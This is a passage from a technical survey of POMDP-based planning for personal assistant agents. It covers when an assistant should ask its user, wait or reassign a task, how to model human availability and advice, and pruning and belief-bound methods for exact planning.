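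Giving a forbidden action a value of minus infinity works well if the rule refers to something the assistant can see. For example, the assistant can apply "Never reassign a task on the last day" because it knows the date. If the rule refers to the hidden state, the assistant can't take the action while it gives any probability to a state in which the user has forbidden it. This is because the value of an action is an average over the states that the assistant considers possible, and a single term of minus infinity makes the whole average minus infinity.

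Suppose the user in the two-step example says, "Never take my task away when I'm on track." The value vector for reassigning at once changes from (−4, −4) to (−4, −∞), so even an assistant that is 99% sure the user is behind can't reassign. Only the user's answer can make it completely sure, because the sign of progress is sometimes wrong. The assistant now asks whenever its belief that the user is behind is above 0.125 but below 1, and if the user doesn't reply, it leaves the task where it is.

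In effect, the user has made a handover depend on their confirmation. At $p = 0.9$ this raises the expected cost from 4 to 5.9, mostly because users who are behind and don't reply miss their deadlines. Some users may accept this to keep control of their work, but their colleagues, who also need the task finished, may be less willing to.

A large but finite penalty is more flexible, because its size sets how sure the assistant must be before it reassigns a task without asking. If taking a task from a user who is on track carries an extra penalty of 100, the assistant reassigns without asking only when it is more than about 98% sure that the user is not on track. This may be closer to what most people mean by "never", but the user has to choose the number. Extreme penalties also cause problems for the planning software. The error bounds of some approximate methods depend on the gap between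 the highest and lowest rewards, and Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues found such bounds useless for the task management problem.

Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2007) face the same difficulty in a broader setting in *Asimovian Multiagents*. They turn Isaac Asimov's first two laws of robotics into guarantees for mixed teams of people and software. These laws forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. The software may have imperfect information about the world, so it can't always tell whether an action would break a law. Schurr and colleagues argue that it must detect and overcome such uncertainty while still keeping to the laws. In the two-step example, the software can do that only by asking the user.

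An assistant can also be unsure of the rule itself. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an assistant that doesn't know which side effects its user would mind. If it can't do its job with only the side effects it knows to be safe, it has to ask about others. They look for an algorithm that asks about as few as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. In the task management problem, the user has already stated the rules, and the assistant asks about progress instead.

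Forbidden actions also affect who controls when the assistant makes decisions. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) describes the general problem as choosing whether the assistant, its user or another assistant should make a decision, and presents a user-based and an agent-based formulation. The task management problem has elements of both, because the user sets limits in advance and the assistant works out when to defer within them.

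### The hiring demonstration

In 2007, Gupta and colleagues presented a working system for a stylised hiring process. Three users, Karen, Ray and Ken, had to hire a new employee, and each had an assistant. The job consisted of three tasks, divided into nine subtasks. The system recorded progress on each subtask in steps of 20%, and its goal was to finish the whole job as quickly as possible.

The system combined a POMDP with two existing programs. SPARK, a framework from the research institute SRI International, kept track of the team's plan, and Machinetta coordinated the assistants.

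1. SPARK sent Machinetta the plan, with each person's workload and progress and the subtasks that needed someone to do them.
2. Machinetta distributed the subtasks, using a method that looks for a good allocation across the whole team.
3. For each subtask it assigned, Machinetta used a POMDP to compute a policy for when to wait, ask or reassign.
4. At intervals, SPARK reported the percentage of progress. The policy treated these reports as observations and selected an action.
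5. If the action was to ask, Machinetta put the question to the user through SPARK. If it was to reassign, Machinetta moved the subtask to someone else.

The POMDP chose when to reassign a subtask, and Machinetta's allocation method found the new person. This division keeps each POMDP small because it covers one subtask at a time.

Two assumptions made handovers easier than they would be in most offices. Every team member could do every subtask, though not equally fast. Progress also stayed with the subtask, so if Ray had done 60% of it, Ken could carry on from there. Someone who takes over a half-written report often has to spend time understanding it and may throw some of it away. A model for real use would need to count that loss against reassigning, so the assistant would reassign less readily.

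The model also required a set of transition probabilities for how quickly each person would finish each subtask, or 27 sets for three people and nine subtasks. The designers of a stylised scenario can choose these probabilities, but a real office may have little data for estimating them because some people may have done a given subtask once or never.

Gupta and colleagues presented the system as a demonstration, and it showed that a POMDP policy could run inside a team of assistants and direct their decisions. They did not measure any benefit to users. They did not report a comparison with a team that worked without the assistants, how many handovers were justified, or how people reacted to the questions.

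## What should the assistant do when the user may not answer?

In the two-step example, the assistant knew that its user answered 80% of questions, but a real assistant rarely knows how likely a reply is. The same person may reply within a minute on a quiet morning and not at all during an afternoon of meetings, and the assistant often can't tell whether the user is free. The user's availability is then a second hidden fact, alongside progress on the task.

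### Availability as a second hidden variable

Suppose that an available user answers with probability 0.8 and a busy one with probability 0.2, and let $q$ be the assistant's probability that the user is available. The chance of an answer is $0.2 + 0.6q$. At a belief of 0.4 that the user is behind, waiting is worth −3.5. Asking costs 0.5, and the expected further cost is 2 after an answer and 4 after silence, so

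$$V_{\text{ask}} = -0.5 - 2\,(0.2 + 0.6q) - 4\,(0.8 - 0.6q) = -4.1 + 1.2q$$

Asking therefore beats waiting only if $q$ is above 0.5. At $q = 0.6$ it wins narrowly, by −3.38 to −3.5.

Suppose the assistant asks at $q = 0.6$ and hears nothing. An available user would stay silent with probability 0.2 and a busy user with probability 0.8, so the probability that the user is available falls to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. If the assistant faced the same choice again, another question would be worth only −3.77, so it would wait.

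An assistant with a fixed answer rate, even the correct average of 0.56, would ask again after every silence.

The user may also become available again while the assistant waits. If a busy user becomes available with probability 0.3 in each step, and an available one becomes busy with probability 0.2, the probability that the user is available rises from 0.27 to 0.44 after one step and 0.52 after two. If the task looks the same by then, the assistant asks again. The interval between reminders follows from how quickly users become available, so nobody has to program it.

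### Silence as evidence about the task

We have assumed so far that users who are behind are as likely to answer as users who are on track. But people who are behind may avoid the question. Suppose they answer 40% of the time, and users who are on track answer 80% of the time. If the probability of being behind is 0.4 before the assistant asks, the probability that the user is behind and doesn't answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the probability that the user is on track and doesn't answer is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Silence therefore raises the probability of being behind from 0.4 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 0.67.

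At 0.67 the assistant should reassign the task at the last step, even without an answer. With this plan, asking averages −3.1. An assistant that ignored the evidence would leave the task alone after silence and average −3.7, worse than never asking.

Other people stop reading messages because the work is going well. If the two answer rates were swapped, silence would lower the probability that the user is behind from 0.4 to 0.18, and reassigning the task after silence would be a mistake. Compared with leaving the task alone, reassigning it after silence saves 0.6 with a user who avoids messages when behind, and loses 1.4 with one who stops reading them when the work is going well. The assistant should reassign the task after silence only if it is more than 70% sure that its user is the avoiding kind.

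Silence is also weaker evidence about the task when something else explains it. If the calendar shows that the user is on a flight, they would not answer however the work was going, so the belief should stay at 0.4. The assistant therefore has to track availability and progress together, with a probability for each combination. The five-minute limit in the first Electric Elves assistants used neither kind of evidence.

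### A perfect answer at a fixed price

The simplest formal model of a person as a source of information assumes that the person always answers. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) defines a POMDP in which the only observations come from an oracle, which may be a human or a very accurate sensor. At each step the decision-maker either acts or consults the oracle, which is available in every state and reveals the exact state for a fixed penalty.

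Planning is much easier when nothing new comes in between consultations with the oracle, because the belief then depends only on the last state the oracle revealed and the actions taken since. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of action-states and far outperformed an earlier approximate method.

Their solution idea begins with the MDP that would remain if the state were visible. Solving it gives $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A common shortcut, called QMDP, averages these values under the belief and picks the best action:

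$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The QMDP shortcut treats all uncertainty as if it would vanish after the next step. In the two-step example at a belief of 0.4, it values waiting at −2 instead of the true −3.5, because it assumes the assistant will automatically learn whether to reassign. An assistant that relied on QMDP alone would never accept a penalty to ask a question, so the value of asking has to be worked out separately. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008) describes a method that does this by comparing consulting the oracle with taking an ordinary action. The method is fast but rarely finds the optimal policy, and the paper proposes a version that looks further ahead.

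### People as observation providers

A colleague down the corridor is a poor oracle. Rosenthal and Veloso (2011), in *Modeling humans as observation providers using POMDPs*, put a more realistic idea into their title, and Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, set out the model in full. Their robot travels through an office building, is sometimes unsure where it is, and can ask the people in the offices it passes. The model describes each person by their location and three numbers:

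- Availability, $\alpha$, is the probability that the person gives any answer when asked.
- Accuracy, $\eta$, is the probability that an answer is correct, given that the person answers.
- The cost of asking, $\lambda$, covers the person's time and the interruption. The robot pays it only if the person answers.

If a person responds to a question with probability $\alpha$, and a response is correct with probability $\eta$, the assistant gets a correct answer with probability $\alpha\eta$, a wrong one with probability $\alpha(1-\eta)$, and no answer with probability $1-\alpha$. Once these probabilities are in the observation and reward functions, an ordinary POMDP solver can compute whom to ask and which route to take.

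In the two-step example, if the assistant's belief is 0.4 and the user answers 80% of the time, asking is better than waiting only if more than 85% of the answers are correct.

Rosenthal and colleagues apply no penalty when a person doesn't answer a request, because they assume the request hasn't bothered them. They note that this lets the robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. The assumption is doubtful for an office assistant, since a notification can break someone's concentration even if they ignore it. The assumption also changes the policy. If the two-step example applied the 0.5 penalty only when the user answered, asking would beat waiting whenever $q$ was above 0.22. If $q$ started at 0.6, one unanswered request would lower it to 0.27, so the assistant would ask again. A second would lower it to 0.09, and only then would the assistant stop asking.

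In the model, each question has an independent probability $\alpha$ of being answered, as if the person were a sensor that sometimes fails to respond. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that people differ from such sensors because asking the same person again doesn't produce a different observation. They therefore add a rule that if the policy calls for a question and the person isn't available, the robot uses QMDP to choose the best action other than asking. A hidden availability state gives a similar result without a special rule, but makes the model larger.

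The robot must also learn $\alpha$ and $\eta$ for each person. The learning algorithm sometimes tries a random action and otherwise follows the current policy. Because the robot may not know whose office it is at, it counts each answer or silence partly toward every place where it might be. It computes a new policy only when a statistical test shows that the estimates have changed significantly.

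Rosenthal and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem with two helpers whose true availabilities were 0.7 and 0.4. After 5,000 runs, it estimated 0.67 and 0.41. The algorithm's average reward was 3.0, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values and −0.2 for one that only explored. A robot that never explored averaged 4.7, more than the algorithm, but earned very little when it happened to try the less available helper's route first.

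The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. A robot in a simulation can complete that many, but a personal assistant's user would lose patience long before then. The assistant would have to start from the answer rates of many users and adjust them to its own user.

For a more realistic case, Rosenthal and colleagues used availability data from a study of 78 offices in their building. They modelled the north part of the building as 60 locations, 37 of them offices, with a reward of 100 for reaching a laboratory and a penalty of 1 for each answered question. The policy's route was longer than the shortest one but passed people who were more often available. They expected this to increase the number of successful trips, but they compared only planned routes.

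### How office workers respond to requests

A person may not answer because they are out, in a meeting, or tired of being asked, and the single number $\alpha$ does not distinguish between these reasons. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, gave 50 people a 100-question web survey about CoBot, a robot without arms that needs somebody to press lift buttons for it. Being in a meeting, the number of requests in the past week and the time since the last request each had a statistically significant effect on whether people expected to help.

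People also minded being asked unnecessarily. When nobody else had been at the lift, 69% were willing to help again within eight hours, but only 47% were when they had walked there and found someone who could have helped instead. Users may likewise be less willing to help an office assistant again if it asks about something it could have looked up.

Rosenthal and Veloso's planning formula separates the chance that someone is in their office from their willingness to help, which depends on whether they are busy and on how recently and how often the robot has asked. After each refusal, the robot must plan again over the remaining offices. The 28 offices in their simulation can be tried in about $3 \times 10^{29}$ orders, so the robot instead picks the best next office and assigns any failure a large fixed penalty.

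The robot also has to decide how long to wait by the lift before going to someone's office for help. Rosenthal and Veloso borrowed a rule from the problem of whether to keep renting skis or buy them. The robot waits roughly as long as fetching someone would take, which guarantees that finding help takes at most about twice as long as going straight to an office. In simulation, the rule halved the number of offices visited on a floor where someone came to the lift every five minutes, and cut it by 20% where someone came every ten minutes.

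When CoBot waited for help in the real building, it completed 66 tasks and found help after one minute on average. People were following the robot out of curiosity. In a later trial, after the novelty had worn off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone. A newly installed assistant may likewise get more replies in its first weeks than later.

These survey answers are predictions, made when no robot was interrupting the respondents. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports what people did, though in an online game. Each of 140 participants played an IT administrator with 28 tasks in a virtual office. A mail robot appeared during 20 of the tasks and sometimes asked the participant to lead it to a room. Participants had either no time limit, just enough time to do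 their own task and help, or just enough time for their own task. Of 1,260 requests, they helped correctly with 29%, ignored 45% and clicked "can't help" on 21%.

From these data Nanavati and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability of helping:

$$\Pr(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h - 0.05 - 5.90\,b - 8.60\,b\rho$$

Busyness, $b$, is the minimum time the person's own task needs divided by the time they have, and $\rho$ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked. The hidden variable $h$ is how helpful the person generally is, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The table gives the formula's results for three people, with the outer two one standard deviation from the average.

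| Situation | Less helpful person | Average person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Just enough time to help, asked one time in five | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Just enough time to help, asked every time | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| Too little time to help, asked one time in five | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| Too little time to help, asked every time | under 1% | 1% | 8% |

Frequent requests discouraged people only when they had something else to do. People differ as much as situations do, so a robot that models only the person or only the situation will often ask the wrong person or ask at the wrong time.

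Nanavati and colleagues then let the robot plan with this model, keeping a belief about each person's $h$. The robot may ask someone it knows little about partly to find out how helpful they are. Because the model mispredicted 22% of people's choices, the researchers made the belief change more slowly than it would under the standard formula. A single refusal may just mean that the person didn't feel like helping that day.

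In a second study with 100 people, each participant met this robot and one of two simpler ones. One simpler robot ignored differences between people, and the other ignored the situation. The clearest benefit of the full model in this game was fewer pointless interruptions. The robot using it asked 7.8 times on average and was refused 3.9 times, while the simpler robots asked 9.6 and 10.4 times and were refused 6.4 and 6.9 times. It also reached slightly more rooms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

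Nanavati and colleagues also warn that such a robot sends most of its requests to helpful people. They cite research finding that women tend to be more helpful, or that others expect them to be, so the extra work could fall mostly on women. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly.

### Advice as a noisy observation

Users often answer a question about progress with advice, such as "just give it to Ken". Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, treat such advice as an observation of the hidden state. The assistant considers in which states a sensible person would give that advice, and raises its belief in those. One of their two formulas is

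$$\Pr(\text{advice } a \mid s) \propto e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the adviser's reliability. When $\lambda$ is 0 the advice is random, and when it is large the adviser almost always names the best action. At the last step of the two-step example, the advice "reassign it" raises a belief of 0.4 to 0.64 if $\lambda$ is 0.2 and to 0.99 if $\lambda$ is 1.

Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated a robot collecting rock samples. Without advice, it scored 10.1. When it obeyed every suggestion from an all-knowing adviser, it scored 16.9 and used 8.4 suggestions that differed from its own plan. When it instead used the suggestions to update its belief, it scored 16.4 and needed only 2.8 such suggestions, because each one also informed its later decisions. Robots that updated their beliefs still outscored the unaided robot when more than half of the suggestions were random.

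The method assumes that the user and the assistant want the same thing. A user who says "leave it with me" may be reporting good progress or may just want to keep the task. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) allows for this difference in a system that pays for advice from a language model. Informative advice changes the system's belief, but advice that only proposes an action does not.

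In the 2022 method, the designers choose $\lambda$. A follow-up, *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), makes it part of the hidden state, with five possible values from random to highly reliable. This corrects a serious weakness, since a robot that overestimates its adviser can do worse than one with no advice. On a larger version of the rock problem, a robot that assumed $\lambda = 5$ when the true value was 1 scored 15.0, compared with 21.6 without advice. A robot that learned the adviser's reliability scored 23.6. The designers can also let reliability drift, for example because an operator gets tired. When reliability was constant, allowing for drift lowered the score only slightly, to 23.3.

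### What a fuller model costs

The 2025 method can also cover users who answer carelessly, such as someone who types "nearly done" without checking. The assistant keeps a belief about how reliable the user's answers are and shifts it toward lower reliability when later progress contradicts them. With five levels of reliability, the model needs five times as many hidden states.

If annoyance builds up over repeated questions, the model needs to count recent ones. Suppose the first question carries a penalty of 0.5 and each recent question adds 0.4 to the penalty for the next. At a belief of 0.4 and an 80% chance of an answer, the assistant would still ask after one recent question, but not after two. If it plans ahead, it may save its questions for later, since asking now raises the penalty for later questions. Asmar and Kochenderfer use a similar counter to set a strict limit on the total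 number of questions. A counter makes planning only slightly harder because the assistant always knows how often it has asked. But it can't observe how annoyed the user is, and Nanavati and colleagues' data suggest that the same number of questions may bother a busy person much more than an idle one.

The penalty for an interruption can also depend on what the user is doing. Suppose it is 0.3 if the user is available and 1.5 if they are busy. Busy users are then less likely to answer and also mind the question more, so the threshold for asking at a belief of 0.4 rises from $q = 0.5$ to $q = 0.67$. An assistant that starts at $q = 0.6$ should now wait. If availability already captures the difference in penalty, the model needs no new variable. Otherwise, it must also include the user's activity, for which the calendar is only a noisy signal.

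Each of these additions multiplies the number of hidden combinations. In the small office example in Varakantham's thesis, the assistant always knows the time, so its belief covers only the five levels of progress. Adding two levels of availability, five of reliability and three kinds of activity gives 150 combinations. If the assistant must also track whether each of three colleagues is free to take over, there are 1,200.

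In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) study a robot that explores tunnels and can alert a remote operator when it gets stuck. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful at that moment. The robot uses a neural network to summarise recent history rather than computing an explicit belief about either variable. Jiang and colleagues trained the network on more than 99,000 sequences cut from 134 recorded simulation episodes. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts.

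This replaces most of the planning with training data, but the designers must still decide how to reward an unanswered question. Jiang and colleagues subtract 1 if the robot gets no help but makes progress anyway, and add 1 if it gets no help and stays stuck, because they consider the alert justified in that case. A similar reward for an office assistant would favour repeatedly asking an absent user while the task made no progress.

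## How do belief bounds reduce the work of planning?

The two-step example had only 13 possible plans, but the small office example has far too many to compare one by one. Exact planners work backward from the deadline and discard useless plans after every step, but deciding which plans are useless takes most of their time. In their 2005 paper, Varakantham and colleagues reduced this work by planning only for beliefs that the assistant could come to hold. For example, if a task takes days and the user has barely started it on Monday, the assistant doesn't need a plan for the case where it is almost certain on Tuesday that the task is finished.

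### Building plans one step at a time

A backward planner starts from the last step and makes the plans one step longer at a time. Suppose it has the value vectors of all plans worth considering from Thursday onward and now needs those for Wednesday. It can follow each Wednesday action with any of the Thursday plans after each observation. With $|A|$ actions, $|\Omega|$ possible observations and $n$ Thursday plans, the number of Wednesday plans is

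$$|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$$

*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) also gives this formula and states that the number of vectors can grow double exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions and five observations, this growth produces more than $10^{372}$ plans in five steps if none are pruned.

The planner calculates the value vector of a Wednesday plan in pieces, one for each observation. If the plan starts with action $a$ and continues with a Thursday plan of value $V$ after observation $o$, the piece for $o$ is

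$$V_{a,o}(s) = \frac{R(s,a)}{|\Omega|} + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,V(s')$$

The sum weights the value of each next state by the probability of reaching it and observing $o$. The first term divides the immediate reward equally among the observations, so summing over them counts the reward exactly once.

### Testing whether a plan is ever best

Some plans are easy to discard because another plan is at least as good in every state, but other plans that can be discarded are harder to recognise. In the two-step example with a user who answers only 20% of questions, three of the four plans in this table are each best at some belief, and the fourth is not best at any.

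| Plan | Value if behind | Value if on track |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then leave the task alone | −10 | 0 |
| Wait, and reassign if the sign reads "behind" | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| Reassign at once | −4 | −4 |
| Ask, and reassign only if the answer is "behind" | −9.5 | −0.5 |

No other plan in the table beats asking in both states. Leaving the task alone is worse than asking if the user is behind, and the other two plans are worse if the user is on track. But at every belief, at least one of the three is better than asking. Asking comes closest to the best plan when the probability that the user is behind is 0.3, where asking is worth −3.2 and both waiting plans are worth −3.

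With two states, a graph of the lines shows this immediately. With more states, the planner has to search for a belief at which the plan wins, and it does so with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. For a candidate vector $w$ and a set $U$ of vectors already kept, the program is

$$\max_{b,\,d}\; d \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \cdot (w-u) \ge d \;\text{ for every } u \in U, \quad \sum_s b(s) = 1, \quad b(s) \ge 0$$

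Here $b \cdot (w-u)$ is the average advantage of $w$ over $u$ at belief $b$, and $d$ is the smallest of these advantages. If the largest possible $d$ is positive, the candidate $w$ is best at some belief and the planner must keep it. The largest $d$ for the plan that begins with a question is −0.2, so the planner discards that plan.

A single linear program of this size is quick to solve, but the planner may need to solve one for every candidate. In *Incremental Pruning*, first presented in 1997, Cassandra, Littman and Zhang (2013) found that exact planners spent more than 95% of their time on linear programs.

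### Incremental pruning

The method in the paper's title avoids many of these programs by pruning before the combinations are complete. One backward step goes as follows.

1. For each action and observation, calculate the pieces that come from the old value vectors, and prune each set of pieces.
2. For each action, add the pieces for two observations in every combination and prune the sums. Then add the pieces for another observation, prune again, and continue until every observation is included.
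3. Put the surviving vectors for all the actions into one set and prune it.

Pruning a sum early is safe if some other sum is at least as good at each belief, because adding the same piece to both does not change which is better.

Suppose each of five observations has four pieces. Combining them all at once gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sums to test. Cassandra and colleagues show that the number of linear programs incremental pruning needs is at most the number of vectors left at the end times the total number of pieces. If 12 vectors are left, that is at most 12 × 20 = 240 linear programs.

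Shuttle, one of their test problems, has eight states, three actions and five observations, so it is close in size to the small office example. The better of their two variants planned seven steps in 146 seconds on a workstation of the time, while trying all combinations had not finished after eight hours. But planning nine steps took the same variant 2,768 seconds, about 19 times as long.

*Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (Feng and Zilberstein, 2012, first published in 2004) introduced a variant that works on one region of the beliefs at a time. Each piece is best in some region, and a sum of pieces is kept only if their regions overlap. The method therefore looks only for pieces that are best somewhere inside the current region, which makes the linear programs much smaller. On a test problem with 22 observations, it finished the combining step in 329 seconds, which the earlier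 method could not do in ten hours.

Both methods still plan for every belief, including those the assistant could never hold. The region-based variant divides the beliefs into parts but leaves none out. *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which proposes further ways to speed up incremental pruning, concludes that exact algorithms alone are unlikely to solve large POMDPs.

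### The worst case

A theoretical reason for this pessimism is that finite-horizon POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete, provided the horizon is not vastly longer than the description of the model. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving one.

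In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) trace the hardness result to a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. The result holds even if every state always produces the same observation. If the state is visible and the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$, planning takes time proportional to at most $K^4$. Hidden states make planning harder because the assistant may need its whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. A grid of beliefs can replace the histories, but the number of points in a sufficiently fine grid grows exponentially with the number of states.

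Planning is even harder without a horizon. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems about general POMDPs that no algorithm can solve in every case, such as approximating the highest achievable probability of ever reaching a given target. With a horizon, that problem is solvable in principle.

These results concern the hardest models, and an office assistant's model may have structure that makes planning easier. Dobson and colleagues study one such structure, decodability. A model is decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with at least a fixed probability $\rho$, whatever the true state is. For such models, they give an approximate method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The ordinary readings in the small office example meet this condition. If a reading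 is equally likely to be exact or one level too high, and a finished task always reads 100%, the best guessing rule is right at least five times in nine.

Their result needs no assumption about how the state changes, but belief bounds rely on it changing in limited steps, as work usually does. The bounds don't improve the worst case, and how much they help depends on the model.

### Dynamic states: leaving out what can't have happened yet

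The simplest way to use limited progress is to find out which states are possible at each step. Varakantham calls these "dynamic states". If $S_t$ is the set of states possible at step $t$, the next set contains every state that some action can lead to from a state in $S_t$:

$$S_{t+1} = \{\,s' : T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in S_t \text{ and some action } a\,\}$$

Suppose a task starts at 0% or 25% complete and advances by at most one level per step. At step 2 it can be at 0%, 25% or 50%, so 75% and 100% are impossible. At step 3 only 100% is impossible, and from step 4 onward every level is possible.

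Varakantham's example has 25 combinations of progress and time. A planner that treats them as one fixed set of states uses value vectors of 25 numbers and searches over 25 probabilities in each linear program. With dynamic states, both numbers drop to two at step 1, three at step 2, four at step 3 and five after that.

Fewer states can also mean fewer observations. At step 2 the highest possible level is 50%, so an ordinary reading can't be higher than 75%. If ten value vectors remain from the later steps, there are $3 \times 10^5 = 300{,}000$ combinations with five possible observations but only 30,000 with four.

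Leaving out the impossible states does not change the value of any plan at a belief the assistant could hold. Varakantham proves this by working backward from the last step, where the impossible states have zero weight in every plan's average value.

At an earlier step, the value of plan $p$ in a possible state $s$ is

$$V_p(s) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s' \in S_{t+1}} T(s,a,s') \sum_{o} O(s',a,o)\,V_{p_o}(s')$$

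where $a$ is the plan's first action and $p_o$ is the part of the plan that follows observation $o$. The sum needs only the states in $S_{t+1}$, because by construction no other state can follow $s$. The values for possible states at one step therefore depend only on values for possible states at the next, and the same argument applies at every step back to the start.

The planner can now discard more plans. An ordinary planner keeps a plan that is best only when the task is probably finished at step 2, even though the assistant will never use it. Discarding this plan does no harm later, because possible beliefs lead only to other possible beliefs, and the planner has kept a best plan for each of those.

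### Dynamic beliefs: limiting the probability of each state

Dynamic states treat a level with a one-in-a-thousand chance the same as one with even odds. If the probability that a task starts at the 25% level is at most 0.1, the 50% level is possible at step 2 but may be very unlikely. Varakantham's next technique, "dynamic beliefs", accounts for this by calculating an upper limit on the probability that the assistant could assign to each state.

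The calculation uses the belief update from the first section. For a given action $a$ and observation $o$, let $x$ be the earlier belief and let $s'$ be the state whose probability needs a limit. Two numbers describe each earlier state $s$:

- $c(s) = O(s',a,o)\,T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that the assistant observes $o$ and the next state is $s'$.
- $d(s) = \sum_{s''} O(s'',a,o)\,T(s,a,s'')$ is the chance that it observes $o$, whatever the next state is.

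The updated probability of $s'$ is then

$$b'(s') = \frac{c \cdot x}{d \cdot x}$$

and the upper limit is the largest value of this ratio over all the earlier beliefs that the assistant could have held.

Suppose a task at 0 or 25% advances one level with probability 0.5, and a reading is equally likely to be exact or one level too high. The assistant waits, then gets a reading of 50%. How likely could it be that the task has reached 50%?

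A task that started at 0 produces this reading with probability 0.25, always from a true level of 25%. A task that started at 25% produces it with probability 0.5, and half of these readings come from a true level of 50%. So $c = (0, 0.25)$ and $d = (0.25, 0.5)$. With at most 0.1 of the starting probability on 25%, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.1}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.025}{0.275} \approx 0.091$$

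An assistant with no limit on its starting belief could have reached 0.5.

When each earlier probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the maximum of $c \cdot x / d \cdot x$ is the largest of the ratios $c(s)/d(s)$ for the individual states, because $c \cdot x / d \cdot x$ is a weighted average of them. It reaches this maximum when the assistant starts out certain of the state with the largest ratio. If the earlier belief has its own limits, those limits may rule out certainty, and the probability then has to be spread over several states.

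#### Why the obvious order can fail

We can get the wrong answer if we give the state with the highest $c/d$ as much probability as its limit allows, then continue with the next highest until the probabilities add up to 1. Consider three earlier states, each with a limit of 0.5.

| Earlier state | $c$ | $d$ | $c/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

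Filling the states in order of $c/d$ puts half the probability on state 1 and half on state 2. Out of 100 cases, 50 are then in each state. The observation appears in 45 + 25 = 70 cases, and the next state is $s'$ in 35 + 15 = 50 of those. The ratio is 50/70, or about 0.714.

If states 1 and 3 share the probability instead, the observation appears 45 + 2.5 = 47.5 times, and the next state is $s'$ in 35 + 1.25 = 36.25 of these. The ratio is 0.763, which is the maximum. Although state 3 has the lowest $c/d$, probability that can't go to state 1 lowers the ratio least when it goes to state 3, because state 3 hardly ever produces the observation.

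The mistake makes the upper limit of 0.714 too low. A planner that used it would rule out some beliefs that the assistant can reach, and could discard the plan needed for them. The largest single ratio, 0.778, is quick to calculate and never excludes a reachable belief, though it is slightly higher than necessary.

Varakantham also warns that the simple order can fail, but the example printed in the thesis doesn't show this, because the simple order finds the maximum there, 0.765.

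#### The right order

The correct method follows from the conditions for a maximum. Write $y$ for the ratio $c \cdot x / d \cdot x$ and $u_k$ for the upper limit on the earlier probability $x_k$. The Lagrangian, which combines the ratio and its constraints in one expression, is

$$L = \frac{c \cdot x}{d \cdot x} + \lambda\Big(1 - \sum_k x_k\Big) + \sum_k \mu_k x_k + \sum_k \nu_k (u_k - x_k)$$

with $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ at least 0. The multiplier $\mu_k$ can be positive only if $x_k = 0$, and $\nu_k$ only if $x_k = u_k$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_k$ to zero gives

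$$\frac{c_k - y\,d_k}{d \cdot x} = \lambda - \mu_k + \nu_k$$

The left side is the rate at which the ratio rises as state $k$ gets more probability. It depends on the state only through $c_k - y\,d_k$, which can serve as the state's score. The equation has three cases:

- A state filled to its limit has a score of at least $\lambda\,(d \cdot x)$.
- A state with some probability, but less than its limit, has a score of exactly $\lambda\,(d \cdot x)$.
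- A state with no probability has a score of at most $\lambda\,(d \cdot x)$.

No shift of probability from one state to another would help, so the planner should fill the states with probability in order of their scores, highest first.

The scores depend on $y$, which the planner has not yet found. But each score is a straight line in $y$, so two states change places in the order only where their lines cross. The lines for $N$ states cross at most $N(N-1)/2$ times, which divides the possible values of $y$ into at most $N(N-1)/2 + 1$ intervals, each with a fixed order. The planner starts with the highest interval, fills the states in that interval's order and calculates the resulting ratio. If the ratio lies inside the interval, it is the maximum. Otherwise the planner moves to the next interval down.

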